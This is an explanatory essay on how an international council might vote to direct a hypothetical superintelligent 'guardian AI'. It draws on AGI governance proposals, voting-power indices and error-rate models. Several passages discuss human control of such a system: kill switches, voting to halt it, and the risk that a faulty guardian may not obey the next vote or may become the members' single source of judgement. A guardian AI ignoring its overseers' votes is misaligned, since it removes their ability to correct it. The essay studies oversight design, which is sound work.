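# Voting rules and vetoes in an international body that directs a guardian AI

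## What a guardian AI is and what its governing body would vote on

A guardian AI is a hypothetical superintelligent system, far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, with the power to stop dangerous technology, attacks or wars anywhere in the world and a limited mandate to use that power. If several countries built one together, they would need a governing body, such as a council or assembly, to give it orders. That body's voting rule would determine who could start the guardian, stop it or give it a different task. Nobody has built such a system or founded such a body. The nearest evidence comes from institutions like the UN Security Council and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Any claims about the guardian itself are inferred from these institutions, voting theory or written proposals.

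### Goertzel's AI Nanny

An early version of the idea is the "AI Nanny" in AI researcher Ben Goertzel's *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). Goertzel reasoned that people cannot in practice halt technology, that doing great damage takes less money and skill every decade, and that governments will fall further behind in watching for it. He also thought a machine that only keeps order should be much easier to build than one that people could trust to remake the world. He therefore suggested building the easier machine first and using the time gained by delaying the Singularity, the point at which self-improving AI changes the world faster than people can follow.

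Goertzel's AI Nanny would be smarter than people by about as much as people are smarter than apes. It would be connected to surveillance systems worldwide, factories, buildings and self-driving cars, and it would control a huge force of robots. Its built-in goals include preventing technologies that threaten its work and helping to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, a much broader role than that of a guardian with a limited mandate. It must hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, but this limit is loose. Goertzel admits that the number is somewhat arbitrary and adds that people could launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries if the hard problems are still unsolved. The journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also allows for a Nanny that forestalls the Singularity for good, although a year earlier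 one of Goertzel's premises was that a permanent constraint is undesirable.

Goertzel's proposed AI Nanny has no governing body and no votes. Instead, it has a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance. It also has an instruction to stay open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals. The AI therefore estimates what a majority would oppose without a vote, and people can advise it but not command it. One objection is that somebody might spot a fatal flaw just after the launch, when the mistake can no longer be undone. Goertzel candidly replies only "Oops." The lack of a remedy is probably the best argument for giving such an AI a governing body.

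When critics said the plan would take a world government, Goertzel answered, "OK, yes it would … sort of." In his view, either one party would install the Nanny without asking anyone, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more closely than they do now. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) argue in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* that a UN agency able to contain AI would need much swifter controls than the IAEA has, and the authority to use force, which would make it "functionally equivalent to a world government". They expect little support for such an agency unless a spectacular accident comes first.

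Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making a Nanny safe means solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. If they are right, the Nanny is not much easier to build safely than a self-improving AI, although Goertzel proposed it as the easier machine. A weaker system might escape the objection. The weakest on the scale drawn up by Turchin and colleagues is a surveillance network with little intelligence of its own, which only enforces a ban. But states can defy a weak enforcer, and then the voting rule matters about as much as it does in any other agency.

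### How a project's board could come to govern the world

Goertzel's cooperative route has governments coming together first and installing the machine afterwards. It could happen the other way round. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that the first project to build AGI might turn into a world government without anyone having founded one. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. Forethought is a research organisation.)

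The argument assumes that alignment works, meaning that developers can make an AI reliably follow the values and rules they choose. Somebody then has to choose them and write them into a constitution. The text will be unclear in places, and someone will eventually want to change it, so the project needs someone with final authority to interpret and amend it. Whoever has that authority controls how the AI behaves. The most obvious arrangement gives it to the project's governing board, but the same board also controls the later systems that the project builds.

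The project's lead could grow through an intelligence explosion, a burst of progress in which AI does the work of improving AI. If the explosion is large enough, the project goes from AGI to superintelligence before anyone catches up. It then has what MacAskill and Hadshar call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate the world completely. They imagine a project that automates more than 99% of the economy, disarms every other military without bloodshed and stops all rivals from building the same thing. The project's board would then decide what happens to everyone, including whether to hand the power back.

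Several conditions have to hold for this to happen. Alignment has to work, because otherwise the board's votes wouldn't control what the AI does. The intelligence explosion has to be fast and long. It also has to be concentrated, meaning the project can manage it without relying on outsiders. Finally, nobody else can be able to step in quickly enough to check the project.

It also matters who the developer is. A private company is the least likely candidate, because its own government can watch it and seize it. A single government's project doesn't face that risk, but other countries can threaten war or withhold parts for making chips until they get access to the model weights (the numbers that make up the trained AI). A consortium of governments is harder to threaten, since it may include the whole chip supply chain and leaves fewer strong adversaries outside. MacAskill and Hadshar favour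 a multilateral project because it spreads control, but the rest of the world would also be least able to restrain such a project. Most of the restraint would have to come from inside, through the voting rule.

They call the scenario speculative and hold their recommendations weakly. But the argument needs fewer assumptions when applied to a guardian AI. A system that can stop dangers anywhere has worldwide reach by definition, whether or not there is an intelligence explosion. The rest of the argument is simpler: the people who vote on the mandate decide whatever its text leaves open.

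A footnote to the forum copy, MacAskill and Hadshar's *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026), gives a rough idea of how the risk of an attempt at autocracy depends on the number of leaders who would have to act together. If the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of authoritarian impulses at any one time, a project with one leader in charge runs a 20% risk of such an attempt. If the voting rule means that *n* leaders would have to act together, the risk is 0.2 to the power *n*, or 0.16% for four leaders.

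However, this calculation is too optimistic because it gives only the chance that four particular leaders all go bad. In a council of nine where any five can carry a vote, the chance that at least five go bad is about 2%, and even that figure assumes that leaders go bad independently. Ebenezer Dukakis, a reader of the forum copy, argued that they might not, because people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home, so a club of democracies could end up as a single polity with a single point of failure.

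### Why existing bodies are only a partial guide

A Security Council resolution depends on states to lend troops or cut off trade, and they often do less than they promised. Turchin and colleagues point out that when the IAEA fails, a coalition has to follow up with sanctions or an invasion. A guardian AI, if it works as intended, carries out the order itself, so a foolish vote that would fail today because states complied half-heartedly would take full effect.

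Members also could not resist the guardian or escape it by leaving. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. A state could still leave a guardian's governing body, but the guardian would go on operating on its territory. This probably changes the politics of voting more than anything else. A great power can tolerate losing some votes today because it can ignore the results. If states could not do that, they would have good reason to fight much harder over the voting rule before signing.

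Speed also matters, because a stolen AI model or an engineered virus could do its damage in days or hours. Diplomacy in late 2026 moved more slowly. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November, they agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to the US Treasury secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons ended that month with an agreement to continue discussions for two more years but no commitment to binding rules, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Britain hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI during its 2027 presidency of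 the G20, but the four guardrails in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) are principles for developers and governments, and they create no joint authority to command anything.

### The terms of voting

In a council of nine states with one vote each, a *simple majority* is more than half of the votes cast, which is five if all nine vote and fewer if at least two abstain. A *qualified majority* is any required share above one half. If that share is two-thirds and all nine vote, a proposal needs six votes, so four states can defeat it by voting against it. A group just large enough to defeat a proposal is a *blocking minority*. A *veto* lets one member defeat a proposal however the others vote.

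Under *weighted voting*, members hold different numbers of votes. Suppose one of the nine members has 44 of 100 votes and the other eight have 7 each. If proposals pass by simple majority, the big state needs only one ally. If they need two-thirds, the other eight can't pass anything without the big state because they have only 56 votes between them. The big state then has a veto that isn't written in the treaty. A member's *voting power*, meaning how often its vote changes the result, can therefore differ greatly from its share of the votes.

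A *double majority* requires two majorities counted in different ways, such as five of the nine states, together containing more than half of the total population. The *default* is what happens if the body reaches no decision. In most councils, nothing new happens. But a guardian AI would already be running, so "nothing new" could mean that it carries on with its last order or that it stops, and the rules have to specify which.

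### The decisions

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a treaty drafted by MacAskill. Its list of major decisions includes limits on what the AI's constitution may contain, when to deploy a model, amendments to the treaty, enforcement, whom to exclude from membership, and whether an outside country is in good standing. These require two-thirds of a weighted vote, and all other decisions require a simple majority. Halting the AI is not on the list. Instead, the data centres have kill switches that the leaders of all founding members can access.

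The governing body of a guardian AI would vote on seven kinds of decision. In each, it can make two kinds of error. A *missed threat* is a failure to act against a real danger. A *wrongful action* is a use of the guardian where there is no danger or no right to act. Which error is worse depends on the decision. No such body has ever voted, so the verdicts below are judgements.

| Decision | Worse error | Main reason |
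|---|---|---|
| Changing the mandate | Wrongful action | A bad new power applies to every later case |
| Finding that a threat exists | Missed threat | A false alarm does little harm if force needs a separate vote |
| Authorising force | Depends on the danger | A missed catastrophe may be final, but so may a wrongful attack |
| Renewing or updating the system | Missed threat for a short renewal, wrongful action for an update | A short term soon expires, while a faulty update may outlast any vote |
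| Halting the system | Wrongful action | A second vote can end a mistaken pause |
| Appointing officials | Wrongful action | A deputy can fill an empty post, but a corrupt official can mislead the whole body |
| Admitting members | Wrongful action, narrowly | A hostile bloc could turn the guardian on its rivals |

It should be easy for the body to vote that a threat exists, because evidence tends to come late. In July, the UN's scientific panel on AI said that policymakers need evidence, but that once it is clear, it may be too late to act on it (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). This reasoning no longer holds if the guardian attacks as soon as the body finds a threat. The finding is then in effect an order to use force, and a false finding does as much harm as a mistaken order to attack.

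The hardest votes would be on the use of force. If a danger could kill everyone, missing it once is worse than carrying out many wrongful strikes. For most dangers, which are smaller, wrongful strikes are the greater concern, because their victims could not fight back or wait for the operation to fail. Turchin and colleagues suggest that military coalitions like the one in the 2003 Iraq war could enforce an AI ban on small "rogue" countries. That coalition is an awkward model because it went to war over weapons stockpiles that turned out not to exist. A governing body could limit the harm from a mistake by voting first on reversible acts, such as cutting the power to a laboratory, and only later on irreversible ones.

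The risks of renewing the guardian's mandate depend on the length of the term. If the term is two years, a mistaken renewal lasts two years, whereas a lapse could leave states that disarmed in reliance on the guardian defenceless. A mistaken renewal for 200 years, on Goertzel's timescale, is close to permanent rule.

A vote on whether to halt the guardian reverses the risks of a wrong yes and a wrong no. A wrong yes leaves the world open to a missed threat, while a wrong no leaves a faulty guardian running. The wrong no is worse, because a faulty guardian may not obey the next vote. But letting any single member trigger a pause is also risky, because an attacker who could bring about a halt would time the attack for it.

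Decisions about membership change the vote count on every other item on the list. A hostile new member may help block action against a real danger or help approve an attack on a rival. Excluding a state is also risky. MacAskill and Hadshar expect that countries outside a project that might become a world government would be more willing to steal the model weights, cut corners on safety or launch strikes to prevent it. They propose giving outsiders large benefits and credible promises about their sovereignty, while giving authoritarian states little formal power. The credibility of these promises depends on how large a vote is needed to break them.

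## How to judge a voting rule: costs, voting power and error

A promise to outsiders is hardest to break when nearly every member must consent to breaking it. But if the same rule covers the use of force, a few members can also stop the guardian from acting against a real attack. Every voting rule involves a trade-off like this. One can compare rules by what they cost the members, by how they divide power, and by how often they lead to missed threats and wrongful actions. Scholars developed these tests for legislatures, juries and ordinary international organisations.

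### Delay and exploitation

The standard account of costs is in Buchanan and Tullock's *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (1962), a chapter of the economists' book *The Calculus of Consent*. They imagine a person who has to choose a voting rule for a group before knowing what the group will vote on, and who faces two costs. *External costs* are the harm that other people's decisions will do to this person. They are greatest if any single member can act in everyone's name, shrink as more members have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because nobody consents to a decision that will hurt them. *Decision costs* are the time and effort of reaching agreement, which grow as more members have to agree. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two.

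Decision costs climb most steeply near unanimity. If a proposal needs five votes out of nine and one member asks too much for its support, the others can turn to another member. If it needs all nine, no member can be replaced, so each can hold out for most of the benefit. Buchanan and Tullock's chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making* gives the example of towns where a fifth of the neighbouring owners can block a change in how someone uses a plot of land. Getting the other 80% to agree is far easier than getting everyone to agree. According to their chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, these bargaining costs are the only reason a rational person would want a weaker rule.

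Both external costs and decision costs would be unusually high for a guardian AI. Buchanan and Tullock thought that where a decision could take away someone's property or basic rights, that person might accept long delays to keep something close to a veto, or might prefer to have no collective decisions at all. An order to use a guardian against a state is a decision of this kind. But decision costs also include the benefits people lose when they fail to reach a bargain, and here the lost benefit is protection from threats that the body fails to act on.

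Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, apply the same reasoning to states, but call Buchanan and Tullock's external costs *exploitation costs*. They find every major voting system unsatisfactory, and blame this more on the difficulty of the design problem than on the selfishness of great powers. They think quadratic voting could solve that problem in theory. Members would buy votes on the issues they care about, at a total price that rises with the square of the number of votes. A state that expected the guardian to attack it would presumably spend everything it had, so the result might depend on which states had the most money.

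Buchanan and Tullock drew their cost curves without calculating them. *The Value of Formalism* (Dougherty, Edward and Ragan, 2013) uses simulated votes to find their shape. In one simulation, 100 voters consider a single proposal. Of these, 35 belong to a group that tends to lose from it, 35 to a group that tends to gain and 30 to a group in between. The average loss drops sharply as the required number of votes rises from 45 to 55, and it is close to zero above about 60, so unanimity protects these voters hardly any better than a 60% rule does.

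This result doesn't apply well to a guardian. Losses vanish in the simulation because a proposal that divides the voters so evenly almost never gets 60 votes. A proposal aimed at one member could get far more than that. In a council of nine where eight votes are enough, eight states can still send the guardian against the ninth. A state without allies is a likely target, and only a veto would protect it.

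Strict voting rules give more weight to the mistakes of a few voters. When Dougherty and colleagues gave one group a systematic tendency to misjudge its own interests, high thresholds blocked proposals that would have benefited everyone.

### What existing organisations chose

*Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) collected the founding rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations set up between 1944 and 2005. About 45% chose some form of majority voting with equal votes, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026).

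An organisation's choice of voting rule depends heavily on its purpose. In Blake and Payton's statistical model, dealing with international security raises the probability of unanimity by 48 percentage points, and being a bank or fund raises the probability of weighted voting by 76 points. Having a major power among the founders raises the probability of weighted voting by 8 points. Unanimity also becomes less likely as the number of founders grows. Among organisations that are not security or economic bodies and have no major powers, those with five founders have about an even chance of choosing unanimity. The chance falls to about a quarter with 15 founders and to almost nil with more than 40.

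A guardian's governing body would be a security organisation, which points to unanimity. It would also need the great powers, which points to weighted voting, and it might have a very large membership, which points to majority voting. Precedent therefore doesn't settle much. The data are also incomplete, because Blake and Payton recorded only the rule for ordinary business in each organisation's highest body, and they could not find the rule for about a fifth of the organisations they looked for.

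A popular rule doesn't necessarily work well. Sommerer and colleagues (2021) found that international organisations are better at taking decisions when they pool authority, meaning that a majority can bind the rest. Forethought also summarises a survey of about 1,000 delegates to about 50 organisations, which linked consensus rules to lower ratings for solving problems. Neither finding measures how often an organisation does the wrong thing, which would matter at least as much as getting things done if nobody could resist the organisation.

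### Unanimity as a substitute for enforcement

A third of organisations use unanimity even though it is slow. Maggi and Morelli (2003) argue in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* that they do so because nobody can force a sovereign state to obey a vote it lost.

In this model, *N* countries vote on whether to take a common action, such as going to war or adopting a currency. The action works only if every country takes part, and each then gets a benefit *B*. Taking part costs a supporter *L*, which is less than *B*, and costs an opponent *H*, which is more than *B*. Each country knows only its own cost. The countries choose the voting rule before any of them knows which side it will be on.

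Suppose first that some outside power can enforce the result. The best rule is the one that produces the largest total gain, and it requires this many votes, rounded up to a whole number:

*N* × (*H* − *B*) / (*H* − *L*)

Suppose a council has nine members, and an action brings each of them a benefit of 1, at a cost of 0.5 to each supporter and 1.8 to each opponent. The formula gives about 5.5, so a proposal needs six votes. With six supporters, the supporters gain 3 in total and the opponents lose 2.4, so the action is worth taking. With five, the total gain falls to 2.5 and the total loss rises to 3.2, so it isn't.

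Without an enforcer, an outvoted country can refuse to take part, which saves it *H* − *B*, or 0.8 in the example. The others can punish it only by ending their cooperation. It therefore obeys if 0.8 is no more than δ*U*/(1 − δ), where *U* is what the average future vote is worth to it and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the next vote compared with the present one. If *U* is 0.1, δ has to be at least 0.89. Governments that expect to last will have a high δ, and so will members of organisations that vote often.

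When δ is too low, countries defy any majority decision, so unanimity is the best rule they will obey. Raising the required majority from six votes to eight wouldn't help, since a country on the losing side would save just as much by defecting. Requiring all nine votes solves the problem because no country can then be outvoted. In the model, a country gains more by defying a decision the more it dislikes it, which may also explain why the European Union keeps unanimity for foreign policy and the admission of members but settles more technical matters by majority.

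Maggi and Morelli built their model for organisations without an enforcer, and that lack is their reason for unanimity. A guardian AI would be an enforcer, so the reason would disappear, though this is an inference from their model.

The formula for enforceable votes doesn't support a simple majority for every decision, because the required majority grows with the losers' cost. If opponents in the council of nine face a cost of 3 instead of 1.8, a proposal needs eight votes, and if they face a cost above 5, it needs all nine. A state that expects the guardian to disable its army or bring down its government might put the cost far above 5. The formula would then require unanimity again, this time as a protection against exploitation. But the benefit could also be huge. If the action would save every member from a catastrophe, so that *B* is 15 and *H* is 20, three of the nine votes are enough.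 The formula therefore supports different thresholds for different dangers, provided the members can agree on how large a danger is.

The model's least realistic assumption for a guardian is that countries don't know which side they will be on. North Korea, for example, could guess. Maggi and Morelli acknowledge that countries often know their future interests. They suspect, though they have not worked it out, that the most powerful countries would then receive vetoes, because those countries lose least if the organisation breaks up. With a guardian, this bargaining advantage would probably be strongest before launch.

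Weak states also could not protect themselves from a guardian by leaving the organisation that directs it. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied international organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses are more common where members decide by majority or weighted voting than where they decide unanimously. They see the right to leave as insurance for states that might lose votes, which want a way out if the organisation turns against them. With a guardian, the voting rule would have to provide that protection instead.

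### Measuring voting power

The cost models above mostly treat members as equals, but many councils give some members more votes than others or add vetoes. Two indices measure each member's voting power.

The *Banzhaf index*, named after the lawyer John Banzhaf, counts the combinations of yes and no votes by the other members in which a given member's vote decides the outcome. Dividing that count by the total for all members gives the member's share of power. In the council described earlier, one state has 44 of 100 votes, eight states have 7 each, and proposals pass by simple majority. The eight small states can vote in 256 ways, and the big state decides the outcome in 254 of them, all except the two in which they all vote the same way. Each small state decides the outcome in only 2 of the 256 combinations of the other members' votes. The big state therefore has 94% of the power with 44%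 of the votes, while each small state has less than 1% of the power with 7% of the votes.

The *Shapley-Shubik index*, from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik, is based on every order in which members could join a proposal one at a time. A member is pivotal if its arrival gives the proposal enough votes to pass, and its index is the share of orders in which it is pivotal. In the same council, the big state is pivotal unless it joins first or last. Its index is therefore seven out of nine, or 78%, and each small state's is just under 3%.

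The UN Security Council, for example, has five permanent members with vetoes and ten elected members without them, and a decision on a matter of substance needs nine votes. If abstentions are counted as votes against, for simplicity, a proposal passes only if all five permanent members and at least four elected members support it. The elected members can vote for or against in 1,024 combinations. In 176 of these, fewer than four are in favour, which leaves 848 winning coalitions. The whole council can vote in 32,768 combinations, so only 2.6% of possible coalitions win. If any nine members could pass a decision, 9,949 coalitions would win, or 30.4%.

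An elected member's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orders of the members in which it comes ninth, after all five permanent members and three other elected ones. That share is 84 out of 45,045, or about 0.0019. The ten elected members together have less than 2% of the power, and the permanent members split the rest, with about 0.196 each.

| Measure | Permanent member | Elected member | Every member, if any nine votes sufficed |
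|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik index | 0.196 | 0.0019 | 0.067 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.167 | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Chance that its vote decides the outcome | 5.2% | 0.5% | 18.3% |

A permanent member of the Council is about 105 times as powerful as an elected one on the Shapley-Shubik index, but about 10 times as powerful on the Banzhaf index. The ratios differ because the Shapley-Shubik index gives more weight to large coalitions, where a permanent member can still block a proposal that everyone else supports. An elected member's vote matters only when a proposal has exactly the votes it needs. The elected members' combined power is well below their two-thirds share of the votes on both indices, though neither ratio is the true one.

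The last row of the table, perhaps the most useful for a guardian, shows that a permanent member's vote decides the outcome less often than it would if nobody had a veto, because one of the other four vetoes has usually blocked the proposal already. A great power that insists on a veto, and has to grant the same to its rivals, gains protection from the guardian but gives up much of its ability to use it. If stopping the guardian takes the same kind of vote as starting it, one permanent member can also keep a faulty guardian running.

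All these numbers are calculated as if every coalition, or every order of joining, were equally likely. But states talk before they vote and often agree, which is how the Council has adopted more than 2,700 resolutions. So the indices can't predict how often a council will act. They are better suited to comparing rules before anyone knows what the votes will be about, as the founders of a governing body would have to do.

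### How often a council gets it wrong

Power indices don't account for the possibility that members want the same thing but are unsure of the facts. When a governing body votes on whether a laboratory is building a deadly virus, most members may want to act if it is and hold back if it isn't. In that case, a good rule is one that helps them reach the right answer.

Suppose five members each judge a threat correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so one member's error doesn't make another's more likely. If three votes are enough to act, the council acts on 94% of real threats and 6% of false ones. If the vote must be unanimous, it acts on 33% of real threats and only 0.03% of false ones.

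False reports may far outnumber true ones, and the percentages don't reflect this. The last two columns of the table assume that the council considers 1,000 reports, of which ten are true.

| Votes needed out of five | Real threats acted on | False threats acted on | Missed threats | Wrongful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.97% | 67% | almost none | 666 |
| Two | 99.3% | 26% | 0.1 | 260 |
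| Three | 94% | 6% | 0.6 | 57 |
| Four | 74% | 0.7% | 2.6 | 7 |
| Five | 33% | 0.03% | 6.7 | 0.3 |

Simple majority does very well in the first two columns and allows action against nine of the ten real threats. But it also allows 57 attacks on people who had done nothing. Which rule is best depends on how bad a missed threat is compared with a wrongful action. On these numbers, unanimity is best if a missed threat is less than about 1.5 times as bad, four votes if it is 1.5 to 25 times as bad, and three votes if it is 25 to about 400 times as bad. For a danger that could kill everyone, even two votes could be the right threshold, though most of the council's attacks would then hit innocent targets.

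The weak point of the example is its assumption that members judge independently. Allies share intelligence, read the same reports and listen to one another. Suppose that half the time all five members adopt the verdict of one shared source, which is also right 80% of the time, and otherwise judge independently. A council that needs three votes then acts on 87% of real threats and 13% of false ones, which is somewhat worse than before. The change is much more serious under unanimity. The council now acts on 10% of false threats instead of 0.03%, because requiring all five votes gives no extra protection when every member relies on the same mistaken source.

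A guardian AI could easily become the members' shared source of information. It would probably have more information about hidden laboratories and troop movements than any government, so members would be tempted to ask it whether a threat was real. Their five votes would then reflect a single judgement, made by the AI they were supposed to control. For the vote to work as a check, at least some members would need their own satellites, inspectors and analysts.

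### Why unanimity can backfire

The example also assumes that members vote for what they believe. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer challenged this assumption in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), a paper about juries. Under a unanimity rule, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who privately leans towards innocence can therefore think, "If my vote matters, everyone else has seen evidence of guilt, so I am probably wrong," and vote to convict. If enough jurors reason this way, a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence of guilt than it seems, and making the jury larger doesn't reduce the chance of convicting an innocent person to zero.

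The same reasoning can be applied to the council of five, assuming that real and false threats are equally common and that members consider both errors equally bad. A member who sees no threat will not always vote to act, because if everybody did, the others' votes would carry no information. No member gains by changing strategy when each one who sees no threat votes to act about 56% of the time. Under unanimity, the council then acts on 63% of real threats and 11% of false ones. A council that needs only three votes acts on 94% of real threats and 6% of false ones, and its members have no reason to vote against their own judgement.

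This doesn't mean that unanimity is always the more dangerous rule. In the model, members don't talk before voting. If they shared all their evidence and wanted the same outcome, nobody would have to guess what the others had seen, and the problem would go away. States do confer, but they also hide their sources, sometimes lie about what they know, and have different interests. A government that fears the guardian might be used against an ally will vote no whatever the evidence, and unanimity then has its usual problem, that the body acts too rarely. The danger Feddersen and Pesendorfer describe is greatest among like-minded members who trust each other's judgement but can't share their secret evidence.

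### A model of joint retaliation

The closest thing to a test of voting rules for a shared weapon is a model by a researcher at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) considers a coalition that jointly owns its deterrent and must vote on whether to retaliate. No such coalition exists today. American nuclear weapons in Europe remain under US control, and plans for a jointly owned NATO force were never carried out.

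The adversary in the model either plans an attack or doesn't. Each member has some probability of voting to retaliate if the attack is real, and a lower one if the alarm is false. The coalition retaliates if the total of these votes, which may have different weights, reaches a threshold. A rational adversary who knows the rule attacks only if the chance of retaliation is below *B*/(*B* + *C*), where *B* is the gain from an unpunished attack and *C* is the loss from retaliation. A higher threshold makes accidental retaliation less likely, but it also makes the threat less credible.

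Aambø tried seven ways of weighting the votes of four members in 14 sets of made-up probabilities. The score for each weighting is the chance that a real attack will produce a higher vote total than a false alarm, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Equal votes did best, averaging 0.932. Giving extra votes to members with better technology did almost as well, at 0.931, and leaving the decision to one member did worst, at 0.719. Unequal weights helped when they matched the members' ability to tell attacks from false alarms, but did harm when the member with the most votes was the worst judge. In one such case, letting one member decide was worse than tossing a coin.

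One of the weightings, a "veto scheme", scored 0.902, but we can learn little about vetoes from it. One member has 2.5 of the 4 votes and the others have 0.5 each. If the threshold is 2, the big member alone decides whether to retaliate, so it is a dictator. The average best threshold for this scheme was only 0.84, and at that level two small members can order retaliation without the big one. The big member has a true veto, meaning that it can block the others but cannot act alone, only when the threshold is above 2.5.

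With equal votes, the best threshold was two out of four. Aambø calls this majority rule, although the paper defines a majority as more than half and two is exactly half. The coalition retaliated after 92% of real attacks and 12% of false alarms, excluding one set of probabilities in which members could barely tell the two apart. At that rate, an attack would be worthwhile only if the attacker's gain was at least 11.5 times its loss from retaliation.

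A 12% chance of striking the wrong party, or striking when nothing has happened, is hard to accept for nuclear weapons, let alone for a guardian AI. Aambø's method ranks this result best because it picks the threshold with the largest gap between the percentage of real attacks that lead to retaliation and the percentage of false alarms that do. This ignores how rare real attacks are and which error does more damage. In the set where members judge best, each member votes to retaliate after 85% of real attacks and 5% of false alarms. Requiring two votes then leads to retaliation after 98.8% of real attacks and 1.4% of false alarms, while requiring three leads to retaliation after 89% and 0.05%. If only ten alarms in 1,000 are real, requiring three votes is better unless a missed attack is at least about 14 times as bad as a mistaken retaliation.

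Aambø presents the results as illustrations and admits that independent judgements are "highly unlikely in a real scenario". The model also assumes that members vote sincerely and that the adversary can only attack or stay quiet. A real adversary who knew the rule could try to bribe, threaten or deceive the voters. To stop a council of four from acting, it would have to win over three members if two votes were enough to act, but only one if the council needed unanimity.

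## One state, one vote

The simplest voting rule gives every state one vote, whatever its size. The UN General Assembly and the governing board of the IAEA both use this rule. The IAEA board decides by simple majority whether a state has broken its promises about nuclear material. Under this rule, Tuvalu, with fewer than 10,000 people, would have as much say over a guardian AI as India, with almost 1.5 billion.

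### The case for equal votes

The legal argument starts from *sovereign equality*, the principle that no state has legal authority over another. The UN Charter and the IAEA's founding statute both adopt it. At the Hague peace conference of 1907, the Brazilian delegate Ruy Barbosa used it to oppose a plan for a world court that would have given the great powers permanent judges. The conference never agreed on how to choose the judges, and the plan failed. But legal equality doesn't strictly require equal votes. The UN Charter also gives five states a veto, which every UN member has accepted.

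A better argument is that equal votes protect small states. A large state can defend its interests with its army, its trade or a threat to walk out. A small state has few such means today, and against a guardian it would have almost nothing except its vote. Poorer countries had a similar worry in 1956, when twelve governments drafted the IAEA's Statute. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the fights over seats on the IAEA's board, records the Indian delegate's warning that a board dominated by a few industrial countries would produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before it.

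Equal votes protect small states as a group but don't stop the rest from outvoting a particular state or region. The drafters of the Statute had an informal understanding that Africa and the Middle East would get two elected seats on the first board. In 1957 the agency's General Conference, where every member has one vote, elected Egypt but passed over Morocco. In 1961 it approved an amendment to guarantee the region three seats, yet elected no African state at the same session. India called this "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". The region's seats were not guaranteed until the amendment took effect in 1963.

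Equal votes also avoid arguments about formulas. The IAEA reserves some board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and members have argued since 1956 about what "most advanced" means. Egypt wanted countries that claimed superiority to prove it. Belgium, then a major uranium producer, thought producers had a right to seats. Mayhew reports that an expert group in the 1990s drew up criteria that won fair support, but its members could not agree on how much weight to give each one. A formula for power in AI would probably be harder to agree on, because countries rank differently on chips, models, electricity and researchers, and the rankings can change within months.

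### How few people a majority can represent

In a body with the UN's 193 members, a simple majority is 97 votes and a two-thirds majority is 129 if every member votes. The UN's *World Population Prospects* (2024) puts the world's population in 2025 at about 8.2 billion. Adding up its country estimates, starting with the least populous member, gives the first three rows below.

| Group of states | What its votes can do | People | Share of humanity |
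|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest 65 | Block a two-thirds decision | 78 million | 0.9% |
| Smallest 97 | Pass a simple-majority decision | 283 million | 3.4% |
| Smallest 129 | Pass a two-thirds decision | 719 million | 8.7% |
| Largest 7 | Neither pass nor block anything alone | 4.2 billion | 51% |

Even with a two-thirds threshold instead of a simple majority, states representing less than a tenth of humanity can order an attack. The higher threshold also lets states with less than 1% of the world's people prevent one.

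These are worst cases, because the smallest 97 members include Israel, Lebanon, Norway and Turkmenistan, which seldom want the same thing. Real blocs include both large and small states. The Group of 77, the main alliance of developing countries, has more than 130 members and, counting China, about four-fifths of the world's people, so when it votes together it has a majority of both states and people. The more realistic problem is a close vote that a handful of very small states decide.

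The countries most able to build a guardian would have to accept a rule that lets states with 3.4% of the world's population outvote them. They accept this in the General Assembly because most of its resolutions are only recommendations. They would probably refuse it for a guardian, and without them the guardian might never be built.

### Equal votes on an unequal board

The IAEA avoids this problem partly by limiting who votes. It has about 180 members, but only 35 sit on its Board of Governors. Under the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board first designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight world regions has no member among the ten, the Board then adds the most advanced member from that region. In practice, these two steps fill 13 seats.

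The General Conference elects the other 22 Board members. Latin America gets five seats, Western Europe and Africa get four each, and Eastern Europe gets three. The Middle East and South Asia together get two, South-East Asia and the Pacific together get one, and the Far East gets one. Groups of regions share the last two seats. Elected members serve for two years and cannot immediately win the same kind of seat again. Designated members serve for one year, but the Board can pick them again every year and generally does. Iran has complained of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership".

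Equal voting applies only to states that hold a seat, and some states can't compete for one. A state that belongs to no regional group is ineligible for election, and no group has to admit anyone. Kazakhstan listed 17 of these "arealess" states in 2023. It had itself been trying to join a group for about 30 years, although it mines more uranium than any other country. The Far East group admitted it only after Kazakhstan announced in 2025 that it would run against the Philippines for the group's seat.

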